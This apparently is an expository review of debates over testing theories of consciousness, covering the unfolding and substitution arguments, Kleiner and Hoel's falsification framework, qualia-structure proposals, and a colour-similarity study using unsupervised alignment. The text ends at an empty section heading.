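# Similarity Judgments and the Structure of Experience as Evidence for Theories of Consciousness: Do They Survive Substitution Arguments?

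## How two systems with the same reports can defeat a theory of consciousness

Scientists who study consciousness use the word to mean experience, such as what it is like to see a blue sky or hear the sea. A theory of consciousness is meant to state which physical systems have experiences, under what conditions, and what those experiences are like. Neuroscientists began to propose such theories in the early 1990s. Anil Seth and Tim Bayne counted 22 neurobiological proposals in a 2022 review, and Albantakis (2025) repeats their observation in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that the number of hypotheses has so far grown as new data have come in.

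Experimenters test theories of consciousness mostly against what people tell them about their experiences. Substitution arguments exploit this reliance by replacing one system with another that gives the same reports but works differently inside, so that the theory's prediction changes even though the evidence is the same. One response is to collect a different kind of evidence, about how experiences relate to one another (red is more like orange than like blue), and to look for the same pattern of relations in a brain or a machine. How much this response can achieve depends on exactly what the substitution arguments prove.

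### Why the evidence is report

In a visual masking experiment, an arrow flashes on a screen, followed by a second arrow that masks it. A volunteer sees both arrows if the gap between them is long, but only the second if the gap is short enough. Even then, the first arrow affects how fast the volunteer responds to the second. In binocular rivalry, the experimenter shows a cat's face to one eye and a house to the other. The images stay the same, but the volunteer sees only one at a time, switching every few seconds. Both experiments study what the volunteer experiences, which the experimenter has to find out by asking.

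Some experimenters don't ask subjects what they experience. Instead, they use an involuntary sign, such as a stereotyped eye movement, that has already been shown to go along with what people report. The sign counts as evidence only because of those earlier reports. Other experimenters assume that a healthy person in front of a red square sees red. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, treat all of these as one procedure, along with inferences from the behaviour of animals and the outputs of artificial networks. In this broad sense, a report is any output from which an experimenter infers an experience.

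A theory of consciousness has to explain which brain activity goes with experience, so testing it by reading the experience directly off the brain would beg the question. Kleiner and Hoel compare this with testing a theory that links temperature to the motion of molecules. A physicist can measure the motion with one instrument and the temperature with a thermometer, and the temperature itself determines the thermometer's reading. Consciousness science has no equivalent of the thermometer because, on the usual assumptions, the subject's physical state fixes both the brain scan and the button press, and the experience adds nothing further to either.

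### Theories of causal structure

Theories differ over what experience depends on. Functionalist theories tie it to what a system does with information. In global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Causal-structure theories tie experience to how a system's parts affect one another, and not only to what the system outputs. In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, for example, the first sweep of signals forward through the visual system is unconscious, and consciousness begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones.

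The most developed causal-structure theory is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from properties that they take every experience to have: it exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. They translate each property into a requirement on the power of the physical substrate's units to affect one another. The substrate of an experience is the set of units whose causal power is least reducible to that of separate parts. Subsets of those units specify causes and effects within the set, and these causes and effects, together with their overlaps, make up the Φ-structure (Φ is "phi"). IIT identifies the experience with this structure. The structure's form corresponds to what the experience is like, and a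 number computed from it, Φ, corresponds to how much experience there is. According to the theory, a network without feedback loops has no integrated information and so no experience. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and argue that it is not even well defined for a brain. Experimenters use proxies instead, the best known of which tracks how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse.

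### The unfolding argument

The best-known substitution argument targets only causal-structure theories, and it replaces a recurrent network with a feedforward one. A recurrent network contains loops, so a unit's activity can later affect that same unit. A feedforward network passes signals in one direction only. Given enough units, either kind can match any input–output function as closely as one likes. So every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart with the same input–output function, usually with many more units. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, call this replacement "unfolding". They then observe that an experiment on consciousness is itself an input–output function, whose inputs are stimuli, including any electrical stimulation of the brain, and whose outputs are button presses.

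Their argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field rest on people's reports about their experience.
2. Any recurrent system has feedforward counterparts with the same input–output function, and the reverse holds too.
3. If two systems share an input–output function, no experiment based on physical measurement can tell them apart, unless it measures their internal workings.
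4. Researchers may not treat a measure of brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

The argument concludes that a causal-structure theory is false if its proponents accept that the unfolded network can be conscious, because the theory says that loops are necessary for consciousness. If they insist that the unfolded network is unconscious, the theory lies outside science, because no permitted observation can distinguish the two networks. Doerig and colleagues imagine two robots with identical behaviour, one recurrent and one feedforward. The only reason to call the first conscious and the second not is prior belief in the theory, so the reasoning is circular.

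They also imagine surgeons replacing the recurrent tissue that processes sound in someone's brain with a feedforward implant that takes in the same nerve impulses and sends out the same ones. The rest of the brain works as before, and the patient still talks about how the rain sounds. A causal-structure theory may nonetheless imply that the patient no longer consciously hears anything.

The construction also works in reverse. One can add a recurrent device with any amount of integrated information to a feedforward network, followed by a feedforward stage that undoes the device's effect on the signal. The output stays the same, but the system's integrated information rises to that of the device. With a suitable device, the system could report seeing the cat in a rivalry experiment while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham.

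Causal structure can still be a useful marker of consciousness. Brains have to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and recurrent wiring usually needs fewer units, so Doerig and colleagues expect integrated information to correlate with consciousness in humans. But they deny that this correlation could ever support the claim that the two are identical. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reject their premises and argue that the same reasoning would disqualify functionalist theories too. Albantakis objects that Doerig and colleagues give no weight to first-person experience as a check on reports.

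### A general account of testing

Kleiner and Hoel set aside networks and loops and asked what any test of any theory of consciousness involves. Suppose a volunteer watches for a faint flash and presses one of two buttons, "seen" or "unseen", while an instrument records activity in the visual system. According to a toy theory, people see the flash if and only if later visual areas send feedback to earlier ones.

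The framework has six ingredients:

- *P* is the class of physical systems that could in principle have taken part, each in a particular state. The volunteer's brain belongs to it, and so does any artificial network that an engineer could connect to the buttons.
- *O* is the class of datasets that measurements on those systems can yield. One dataset, *o*, holds one recording and one button press.
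- *E* is the space of experiences that the theory recognises. Here it has two members, seen and unseen. In IIT its members are whole cause–effect structures.
- *obs* takes a system *p* to the datasets that measuring it could produce. There can be several, because instruments differ and brains are noisy.
- *pred* takes a dataset to the experiences that the theory allows. A theory may narrow the options without settling on one, so *pred*(*o*) is a set.
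- *inf* takes a dataset to the one experience that the experimenter infers.

Although *pred* and *inf* both operate on the whole dataset, they normally use different parts of it. The prediction data, written *o*ᵢ, concern the system's internal workings: in the example, the recording. The inference data, *o*ᵣ, are the button press. There is a falsification at *o* when

*inf*(*o*) ∉ *pred*(*o*),

that is, when the inferred experience is not among those that the theory allows. Such a mismatch shows that the prediction or the inference is wrong, and leaves open which. For this reason Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, insist that a falsification holds only relative to a fixed inference procedure. Two researchers who read the same button press differently can disagree, without either making a logical mistake,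 about whether the theory has failed.

The flash experiment has four conceivable outcomes.

| Recording | Button | Theory predicts | Experimenter infers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feedback | "seen" | seen | seen | match |
| feedback | "unseen" | seen | unseen | mismatch |
| no feedback | "seen" | unseen | seen | mismatch |
| no feedback | "unseen" | unseen | unseen | match |

Researchers who tested fifty volunteers might find only cases that fit the first and last rows, and would naturally count this as evidence for the theory.

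### The first horn: independent data

A substitution keeps the report and changes the prediction. To define it, Kleiner and Hoel fix some inference data *o*ᵣ and gather all the systems in *P* that can produce them. A map *S* from this collection to itself is a substitution if, for at least one system *p* in the collection,

*pred*(*obs*(*p*)) ∩ *pred*(*obs*(*S*(*p*))) = ∅.

∅ is the empty set, so the theory allows no experience for *p* that it also allows for the replacement. A universal substitution exists when there is such a map for every report that can occur in the experiment, though the maps may differ from report to report.

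A single substitution guarantees that the theory's prediction is falsified for at least one of two datasets. The original system and its replacement can yield datasets *o* and *o*′ with the same report, so the experimenter infers the same experience from both. The theory predicts a set of possible experiences for each dataset, and the two sets have no member in common. The inferred experience therefore cannot agree with both predictions.

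A defender of the theory can explain a single mismatch between predicted and inferred experience by holding that the experimenter misread that report. This defence is far less plausible against a universal substitution, which produces a mismatch for every possible report. The defender would then have to hold that every inference from report to experience is wrong, which would leave experimenters with no evidence about anyone's experience.

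It remains to show that universal substitutions exist, which follows from two assumptions. The first is that the theory is minimally informative: for any dataset there is another for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. (Strictly, to allow for noise, the condition covers all the datasets that the same systems could have yielded.) This excludes only theories that never predict a difference in experience. The second is independence: for any two sets of prediction data and any report, *P* contains one system that shows the first set and another that shows the second, both giving that report.

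The proof starts from an arbitrary dataset, with internal data *o*ᵢ and report *o*ᵣ. Minimal information guarantees a second dataset, with internal data *o*ᵢ′, for which the theory predicts something incompatible. Independence guarantees that two systems can both give the report *o*ᵣ, one with the internals *o*ᵢ and the other with *o*ᵢ′. Replacing one with the other is a substitution. Since the starting dataset was arbitrary, the same steps work for every report, and the substitution is universal. This yields Theorem 3.10, which states that if inference data and prediction data are independent, either every inference is wrong or the theory is already falsified.

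In the flash experiment, independence means that *P* contains systems for all four rows of the table, including a device without feedback that presses "seen" and a device with feedback that presses "unseen". Both reports conflict with the toy theory's predictions, so either the theory is false or neither button press reveals what the system pressing it experiences. This holds even though the reports of the fifty volunteers match the theory's predictions.

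The theorem is about systems that could exist, so how much it proves depends on which systems *P* includes. If *P* includes artificial networks, independence is hard to deny. The output of such a network is usually its last layer, and an engineer can rearrange the hidden layers in endless ways, including by unfolding, without changing what the last layer does. The proof also doesn't need full independence. Kleiner and Hoel show that it only requires being able to change a system's internals enough to reach the nearest incompatible prediction while the report stays fixed.

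One could restrict *P* to human beings. Kleiner and Hoel object that the behaviour of all other animals would then have no bearing on consciousness. They add that the restriction might not help, since magnetic stimulation could perhaps change the relevant internals of a human brain without changing the report. This second objection is a conjecture about what such experiments would find, and it carries less weight than the constructions for artificial networks.

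### The second horn: data that cannot come apart

An obvious remedy is to tie the prediction to the report, so that neither can change without the other. Kleiner and Hoel call the extreme version strict dependence. Inference and prediction data are strictly dependent if there is a function *f* such that *o*ᵢ = *f*(*o*ᵣ) for every conceivable dataset. Conceivable datasets include those that would occur only if consciousness were related to matter differently than it actually is. The report then fixes the prediction data by definition, whatever the world is like.

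Behaviourism is the clearest case. Suppose the toy theory drops feedback and holds that people see the flash exactly when they press "seen". The button press now serves as both kinds of data, so the theory must match on every trial. A variant on which people see the flash exactly when they press "unseen" would have to fail on every trial. Anyone who knows the design of the experiment can work out either result without running it.

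Theorem 4.3 generalises this to show that, under strict dependence, a theory is either already falsified or empirically unfalsifiable, meaning that no conceivable dataset could count against it. This is because *f* fixes how prediction data and reports pair up, so the pairs that occur in the laboratory are the only possible ones. If any of them is a mismatch, the theory has already failed, and if none is, no experiment will ever produce one. Kleiner and Hoel suggest that the theorem applies to some versions of global workspace theory, namely those on which the contents of consciousness are part of what the subject can report.

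This challenges the exemption that Doerig and colleagues grant to functionalist theories. They show that a feedforward network can do the broadcasting that global workspace theory requires, so unfolding does not change the theory's prediction. But a functionalist still has to decide whether anything between input and output matters. If nothing does, the second theorem applies. If the algorithm matters, one can try to replace it. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) does this in general form, replacing whatever program the theory was about with the shortest program that computes the same function, which exists for any computable function. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) had argued instead that a very broad class of functionalist theories admits no substitutions. The two results conflict less than they appear to if these theories are immune because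 their predictions follow the input–output function, since a theory whose predictions do so can no longer fail.

### What lies between

Neither theorem covers the cases between independence and strict dependence, which Kleiner and Hoel call lenient dependence. In these cases, inference data and prediction data constrain each other, but neither fixes the other. This would occur in the flash experiment if physical law made feedback always lead to a "seen" press but allowed either press without feedback. Three rows of the table would then be possible. The "seen" button would still have its mismatch, but the "unseen" button would have none, so there would be no universal substitution and the first theorem would not apply. The second would not apply either, because a "seen" press would not determine what the recording shows. The toy theory could therefore fail, and testing it would require checking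 the recording.

In 2021 Kleiner and Hoel knew of no theory or experimental method that met this description. They also allowed for a more radical solution, in which experience affects physical events in ways that physics alone would not predict. Hoel has since tightened the definition, so that a leniently dependent theory must also be free of the mismatches that universal substitutions produce. He proposes theories that ground consciousness in continual learning as a candidate. A fixed lookup table cannot replace a system whose responses change as it learns, provided the tests probe that change. A brain can also learn something that does not yet show in its behaviour, so its reports do not determine the theory's prediction. But this second point describes two systems with the same behaviour and different predictions, which is what a substitution is. The proposal therefore needs later tests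 to reveal the hidden learning, and Hoel grants that he has ruled out only static replacements.

Kleiner and Hoel saw two ways to build a lenient dependence. Theorists could design a theory whose predictions are partly bound to the inferences that experimenters make, or experimenters could find a new kind of inference that is richer than a verdict of "seen" or "unseen". The proposal to use relations among experiences as data is an attempt at the second.

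## The proposal to treat relations among experiences as data

A volunteer who presses "seen" after a flash gives the experimenter one fact about that flash. If the same volunteer rates how alike pairs of colours look, the ratings form a table of how those colour experiences relate to one another. Researchers who want to use such tables as evidence call the pattern of relations a qualia structure. ("Qualia", singular "quale", are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) These researchers hope to find a matching pattern in the brain and to judge theories of consciousness by whether the theories predict it.

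The proposal is attractive partly because people can talk about relations among experiences. Nobody can convey what red is like to someone who has never seen colour, yet people readily agree that red is closer to orange than to blue. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, makes this an axiom, following David Chalmers's observation that we can easily discuss relations between experiences even if the experiences themselves are ineffable.

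The other motive is dissatisfaction with the search for neural correlates of consciousness, in which experimenters compare brain activity when a subject sees a stimulus with activity when the subject misses it. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, object that this method leaves out what seeing the stimulus is like. It also doesn't explain why a particular pattern of activity goes with one experience rather than another. Matching the whole set of relations among experiences to the relations among brain states would seem less arbitrary.

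### Elements and relations

In mathematics, a structure is a set of elements together with relations or functions on them. In an invented example, a volunteer rates how different four colours look, from 0 (identical) to 7 (as different as colours get).

| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Orange | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Yellow | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

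The elements are the four colour experiences, and the table assigns a number to each pair. Researchers call such a table a similarity matrix, or a dissimilarity matrix when, as here, larger numbers mean that the experiences are less alike.

### From quality spaces to qualia structure

*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) traces attempts to represent experience mathematically back to at least 1860, when Gustav Fechner published the founding text of psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. In 1993 the philosopher Austen Clark turned the methods of psychophysics into a procedure for building a "quality space". *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2024) describes this procedure in detail.

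Clark treats two stimuli as producing the same quality only if a person can't tell them apart and they compare in the same way with every other stimulus. The second condition is needed because a person may fail to tell A from B, and B from C, yet still tell A from C. The experimenter then asks the person which of two qualities is more like a reference quality, and records the answers as an ordering. Finally, multidimensional scaling places the qualities in ordinary geometric space so that the distances between them reproduce the ordering.

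Kleiner regards most of this as grounded in experience, but not the geometry. Multidimensional scaling adds infinitely many points that match no quality the subject distinguished, and exact distances that the subject never gave. He sees no reason for these additions except mathematical convenience.

David Rosenthal published the first version of his method in 1991. It requires only a discrimination task. The experimenter varies a stimulus until the subject notices a difference, and all the stimuli short of that point form a region that counts as one quality. The distance between two qualities is the smallest number of regions one must cross to get from one to the other. Kleiner objects that varying a stimulus gradually presupposes some arrangement of the stimuli, and a laboratory can arrange coloured lights in several ways, which produce different spaces. When Kleiner raised this with him,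 Rosenthal answered that only the actual physical arrangement counts. That answer draws on Rosenthal's own theory of consciousness, so a space built on it can't be neutral evidence for or against other theories.

The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his collaborators have developed the qualia structure programme since 2016. They mostly ask people directly how experiences relate, with questions such as "how similar is X to Y?" In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), who write as proponents of IIT, credit the programme with the insight that people find it easier to compare two experiences than to describe one. The programme's modest aim is to learn facts about experience that narrow the field of theories, and its more ambitious aim is to relate qualia structures systematically to structures in the brain.

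### When a position identifies an experience

Kleiner distinguishes two approaches to such tables. A structural approach uses mathematics to describe experiences and makes no claim about what they ultimately are. A structuralist approach adds that structure individuates experiences, because each has a unique position in the web of relations, so a full list of the relations would settle which experience is which. A dualist could use the same similarity matrix as a physicalist, but people often confuse the structural approach with the structuralist one and conclude that anyone who draws up such a matrix must be a physicalist.

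The distinction can be tested exactly using automorphisms, which are rearrangements of a structure's own elements that leave all its relations unchanged. Leaving every element in place always counts as an automorphism, and if a structure has no others, its automorphism group is called trivial. By Kleiner's criterion, structuralism about a set of experiences is true if and only if their structure has a trivial automorphism group.

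The table of four colours passes the test. Its six differences are all distinct, so a rearrangement that preserved them would have to send each pair of colours to itself. Red is the only colour in both the pair with difference 2 and the pair with difference 4, so it has to stay in place, and the same reasoning holds for the other colours. If the volunteer had instead rated red 3 from yellow and 7 from blue, exactly as for orange, swapping red and orange would leave every entry unchanged, and we could not tell the two apart from the relations alone. Most spaces used in mathematics and physics fail the test in a similar way. For example, rotating a plane about a point does not change any distance in it.

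Automorphisms also matter for an old thought experiment in which someone sees green wherever others see red, and red wherever they see green, yet behaves just as they do. The thought experiment works only if the exchange is an automorphism of colour experience. Kleiner points out that CIELAB, the closest approximation to a space of experienced colours, is very uneven and may lack the necessary symmetries. In that case the inverted person would judge some similarities differently, and an experimenter could detect the difference.

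Even a trivial automorphism group proves less than some structuralists want. It gives each of the four colours a unique position, which is enough to pick red out from the other three, but it doesn't follow that being red consists in occupying that position. The six differences among four sounds could be the same as those among the colours, and one of the sounds would then have exactly the same position as red.

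### The appeal to the Yoneda lemma

Tsuchiya and the mathematician Hayato Saigo look for a general reason to think that relations are enough. They find it in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. A category consists of objects and arrows, and it has to meet three conditions:

- Arrows compose: an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C together yield an arrow from A to C.
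- When several arrows follow one another, it makes no difference which neighbours one combines first.
- Every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing.

Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, apply the Yoneda lemma, according to which an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine what it is, up to isomorphism. If the relations, or arrows, into A match those into B in a way that respects composition, then A and B are isomorphic, meaning that there are arrows between them in both directions that undo each other.

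The reasoning is easiest to follow when there is at most one arrow from any object to any other. Suppose exactly the same objects have arrows to A as to B. A has an arrow to itself, so it must also have one to B. Likewise, B has an arrow to A. If experiences formed a category, researchers could characterise a quale without describing it, as astronomers characterise a black hole by its effects on its neighbours.

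Whether experiences form a category depends on the relation one chooses. Tsuchiya and Saigo give a toy example with three objects: the reds of a sunset, a crayon and a glass of wine. An arrow joins two reds if they are nearly indistinguishable. Tsuchiya and Saigo assume that these arrows compose, so if the sunset nearly matches the crayon and the crayon nearly matches the wine, the sunset nearly matches the wine. That may hold for three well-chosen reds, but it fails over a long series of shades that runs from red to orange, even if each shade nearly matches the next. Clark's stricter rule for grouping stimuli deals with the same difficulty.

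Tsuchiya and Saigo acknowledge the problem and point to enriched categories, in which a degree of similarity replaces the plain presence or absence of an arrow. For a table of differences, composition then becomes the triangle inequality, so the difference between red and blue must not exceed the difference between red and yellow plus the difference between yellow and blue. The invented table satisfies this inequality, since 6 is less than 4 + 5 and the other combinations also pass, but real ratings might not. Le (2025) asks in *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces* which relations qualify and whether Tsuchiya and Saigo are right to rest their view of qualia on the lemma.

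Even if the conditions hold, the lemma does not establish structuralism, because it relies on labels. In the altered table, red and orange can trade places without changing the pattern of differences. The lemma still distinguishes them, because red differs by 0 from red and by 2 from orange, while orange differs by 2 from red and by 0 from orange. But we can only use this if we already know which element is red. A structuralist needs the pattern to identify every element without labels. The lemma also uses an object's relations to everything else in the category, whereas an experiment can only sample some of them.

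### Which structure belongs to the experience

One can impose mathematical structure on any collection of things, so Kleiner and Ludwig ask when a structure belongs to experience rather than merely describing it. They argue that a structure doesn't belong to experience just because its elements correspond to qualities of experience and it satisfies the mathematical axioms. If the table of distances between colours satisfies the axioms for distance, so does the same table with every entry doubled. One can even put incompatible structures on the same set of qualities, such as one that separates every quality from the rest and one that groups them into two undivided blocks.

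By their own criterion, a structure belongs to experience if, for each of its relations, something in the experience changes exactly when a shift from one experience to another breaks that relation.

Their worked example uses three colour chips, one of which is a fixed reference. Say that the reference is red, the first chip is blue and the second is orange. The first chip looks less similar to the reference than the second does, and Kleiner and Ludwig count this felt comparison as part of the experience. They write *b*₁ < *b*₂ when *b*₁ looks less similar to the reference than *b*₂. Now exchange the colours of the two chips. The first chip is orange and the second is blue, so the relation no longer holds between first and second, and the first chip no longer looks like the odd one out. If the experimenter had instead changed blue to green and orange to yellow, the relation would have survived,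 and so would the felt comparison. The two go together under every such change, so the ordering belongs to the experience. (It is an ordering in the strict mathematical sense only if it is transitive, which Kleiner and Ludwig assume here but regard as an empirical question.)

Numerical distance fails the test. For the 2 in the table to belong to the experience, the volunteer would have to experience red and orange as exactly two units apart, and Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that anyone does. Their positive result follows almost directly from their definition of the ordering, which is based on how the chips look. The negative result is more informative. It rests on introspection but is hard to dispute, and it means that the ratings contain something the experience does not. The experience instead supports comparisons along a row of the table, such as red's being closer to orange than to blue.

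In this case the comparisons still give every colour a unique position. Blue is the only colour that is not the nearest neighbour of any other. The colour nearest to blue is yellow, the nearest to yellow is orange, and the nearest to orange is red.

### What researchers hope to gain

Kleiner cites a list of 39 theories of consciousness and suspects that there are so many because they are easy to produce. Most only sort brain states into conscious and unconscious, and any property that some states have and others lack can do that. A theory that predicts a structure must specify the elements and all the relations between them, and those relations must obey axioms. It has to get six pairwise differences right for four colours and 190 for twenty. In 2024 Kleiner knew of only two theories that define a space of experiences, IIT and expected float entropy minimisation. Neither had accounted for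 a space that experimenters had established independently.

Researchers might also use structure to extract more information from each report. Words and button presses convey very little. Someone who says "red" doesn't specify which red, or what else they saw. Kleiner compares a qualia structure to a map. A walker who measures the angles between three landmarks can work out her position, then learn a great deal from the map that she did not measure. Similarly, a few answers might locate a subject's experience within a known structure and so reveal far more than the answers contain. How to do this in practice is an open question. Researchers must also establish the structure first, and if they derive it from similarity ratings, the additional information in each trial comes from reports that subjects gave earlier.

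Data on relations among experiences would test causal-structure theories more directly than "seen" responses, which show at most that an experience took place. *Beyond accommodation*, a paper on structure in functionalist theories, describes IIT as explaining the structure of experience by the cause–effect structure of a physical system, so a measured qualia structure is the kind of thing IIT ought to predict. Hendren and colleagues sketch a test for colour, where introspection gives them little to work with because redness does not seem to have parts. They would compute the cause–effect structures of groups of colour-selective neurons and check whether the structures for red and orange are more alike than those for red and blue, which would match people's similarity ratings.

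This proposal has not yet been carried out. Researchers know little about which groups of neurons to examine, and the computation would be very demanding. Hendren and colleagues also concede that matching relations are necessary for two experiences to be the same but are not direct evidence that they are.

### Structure as an answer to the unfolding argument

In *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) presented their response to Doerig and colleagues as a step beyond functionalism and behaviourism, towards a science of causal-structure theories. Tsuchiya had begun to outline such a science in 2016. Tsuchiya and Saigo break IIT's identity claim into three tasks: describe the structure of experience, describe the structure of information in the physical system, and assess how similar the two structures are.

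If researchers can carry out these tasks, they will have more evidence than whether two systems behave alike. They could first establish that qualia structures in humans match Φ-structures but not rival candidates. They could then apply the theory to a feedforward network with the same behaviour and conclude that it has no experience because it has no Φ-structure. Doerig and colleagues would call this conclusion untestable, while a defender of IIT would call it an ordinary extrapolation from a theory that had succeeded where researchers could check it.

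The extrapolation depends on treating humans as special among the systems under study. According to the summary in SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a defence of IIT that circulated as a preprint in January 2020 does this openly. The defence accuses Doerig and colleagues of methodological behaviourism, starts from a link between experience and report that is "known to each of us by first-hand experience", and allows researchers to favour a human over a black box because they know what is inside the human. Usher and colleagues, including Tsuchiya, later recommended admitting neural, behavioural and first-person evidence together, and testing theories on humans rather than on systems very different from them. Their recommendation comes close to restricting *P* to humans, which Kleiner and Hoel had resisted.

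In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) deny that a proponent of IIT can appeal to first-person experience in this way. They argue that IIT detaches experience from everything measurable and leaves it with no influence on what people say. If so, nobody has grounds to trust reports about experience, including those on which IIT's axioms rest. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore loses the reason for accepting its axioms. A qualia structure built from ratings faces the same objection, because a rating is also a report. A feedforward network with the volunteer's input–output function would, like the volunteer, rate red 2 from orange and 6 from blue.

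## Similarity ratings and discrimination tests in people

Colour suits experiments on qualia structure because a screen can show many colours quickly and people need no training to say how alike two colours look. Colour also raises the old puzzle of whether one person's experience of red is the same as another's. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected enough ratings to test part of that puzzle experimentally.

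### Rating 93 colours

Kawakita and colleagues recruited two groups online. The 426 colour-neurotypical participants came from the general population. The 257 colour-atypical participants described themselves as colour-blind, and their results on an online Ishihara test, which hides numbers among coloured dots, were consistent with this. Most of them probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

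On each trial, two coloured circles appeared on a grey background for a quarter of a second. The participant then rated the pair from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most dissimilar). The colour-atypical group used a scale from −4 to 4 with no zero, which also has eight steps. Ninety-three colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Each neurotypical participant rated 162 of them and each colour-atypical participant rated 81. Everyone rated their pairs twice, and Kawakita and colleagues excluded anyone whose two sets of answers correlated below 0.5.

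Because each person gave so few ratings, the researchers had to pool ratings across people. They drew 128 participants at random to form a group and took 75 ratings from each, for a total of 9,600 ratings, or about two per pair of colours. They then represented every colour as a point in a 20-dimensional space and adjusted the points until the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible. These distances became the group's dissimilarity matrix. The procedure evens out noise and supplies values for pairs that few people rated. It also guarantees that the matrix satisfies the axioms of distance, whether or not the raw ratings do.

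### Matching colours without labels

Neuroscientists usually compare two such matrices entry by entry, for example red–orange in one with red–orange in the other. This assumes that two people looking at a red patch have corresponding experiences, which is the question at issue. Unsupervised alignment avoids this assumption by using only the distances within each matrix to match the elements of one to the elements of the other.

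Kawakita and colleagues used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. In an invented example of how it works, one group rates the difference between red and orange as 2, between red and blue as 6, and between orange and blue as 7. A second group rates the same three colours, but someone then replaces the colour names with X, Y and Z.

| First group | | Second group | |
|---|---|---|---|
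| Red–orange | 2 | X–Z | 3 |
| Red–blue | 6 | Y–Z | 6 |
| Orange–blue | 7 | X–Y | 7 |

The score for a pairing of the colours with the letters is the sum of the squared discrepancies between each colour difference and the corresponding letter difference. If red goes with Z, orange with X and blue with Y, the only discrepancy is between 2 and 3, so the score is 1. If red goes with X and orange with Z instead, each of the three differences is off by 1, so the score is 3. The other four pairings score between 25 and 41. The first pairing has the lowest score, so X is identified as orange, Y as blue and Z as red.

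The full method also considers pairings that divide a colour among several partners. Mathematicians originally described optimal transport as the problem of moving piles of sand at the least cost, and the picture still helps. Each of the three colours in the first group has a pile of weight 1/3, and each letter has to receive a total weight of 1/3. A transport plan Γ lists how much of each pile goes where. The method looks for the plan that minimises

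Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where *D*ᵢⱼ is the difference between colours *i* and *j* in the first group, *D*′ₖₗ is the difference between elements *k* and *l* in the second, and Γᵢₖ is the amount that the plan moves from *i* to *k*. The sum runs over all combinations of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. A discrepancy adds much to the sum only if the plan moves a lot of *i* to *k* and a lot of *j* to *l*. For the best pairing in the example, the sum is 2/9, because each product of two amounts is 1/9 and the formula counts every pair of colours twice.

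The formula only compares differences between colours in one group with differences between colours in the other, so it doesn't need labels.

Two sets of three colours can be paired one-to-one in six ways, but two sets of 93 can be paired in more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways, too many for any computer to try. The program starts from a random plan and improves it step by step. It can get stuck at a plan that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 200 times from different starting points, adding a term of varying strength that favours spread-out plans and makes good solutions easier to find. They kept the plan with the smallest mismatch.

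The labels were used only afterwards, to score that plan. The top-1 matching rate is the percentage of colours for which the plan moves the largest share to the same colour in the other group. The top-5 rate is the percentage for which the same colour is among the five that receive the largest shares.

### Who matched whom

Kawakita and colleagues repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and averaged the matching rates.

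| Groups compared | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical with neurotypical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Neurotypical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Even between two neurotypical groups, the method matched about half the colours incorrectly. The top-5 rate shows that these errors were usually small, as expected with 93 colours, many of which have close neighbours. Between neurotypical and atypical groups, the method did little better than chance.

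An entry-by-entry comparison would have missed most of this contrast. In the pairs of groups that Kawakita and colleagues present in detail, the matrices of a neurotypical and an atypical group correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two neurotypical groups and 0.91 for two atypical ones. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, matching rates ranged from nearly perfect to chance, even though most researchers would call 0.66 substantial agreement. Kawakita and colleagues think the alignment failed because of a local difference. Reds and greens lie close together in the colour-atypical space and far apart in the neurotypical one, while the overall arrangement is similar.

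Besides differing in colour vision, the two groups used different rating scales and saw the circles in slightly different positions. These differences are unlikely to explain the result, because a change of scale would not bring reds and greens in particular closer together.

A more serious limitation is that the results concern groups. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, which is nearly every pair of the 93 colours. They plan to collect these ratings, but until then the data do not rule out a minority with an unusual colour structure. If one neurotypical person in twenty had one, random sampling would put a few such people in every group of 128, and two groups would still align.

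### Testing for inverted colour experience

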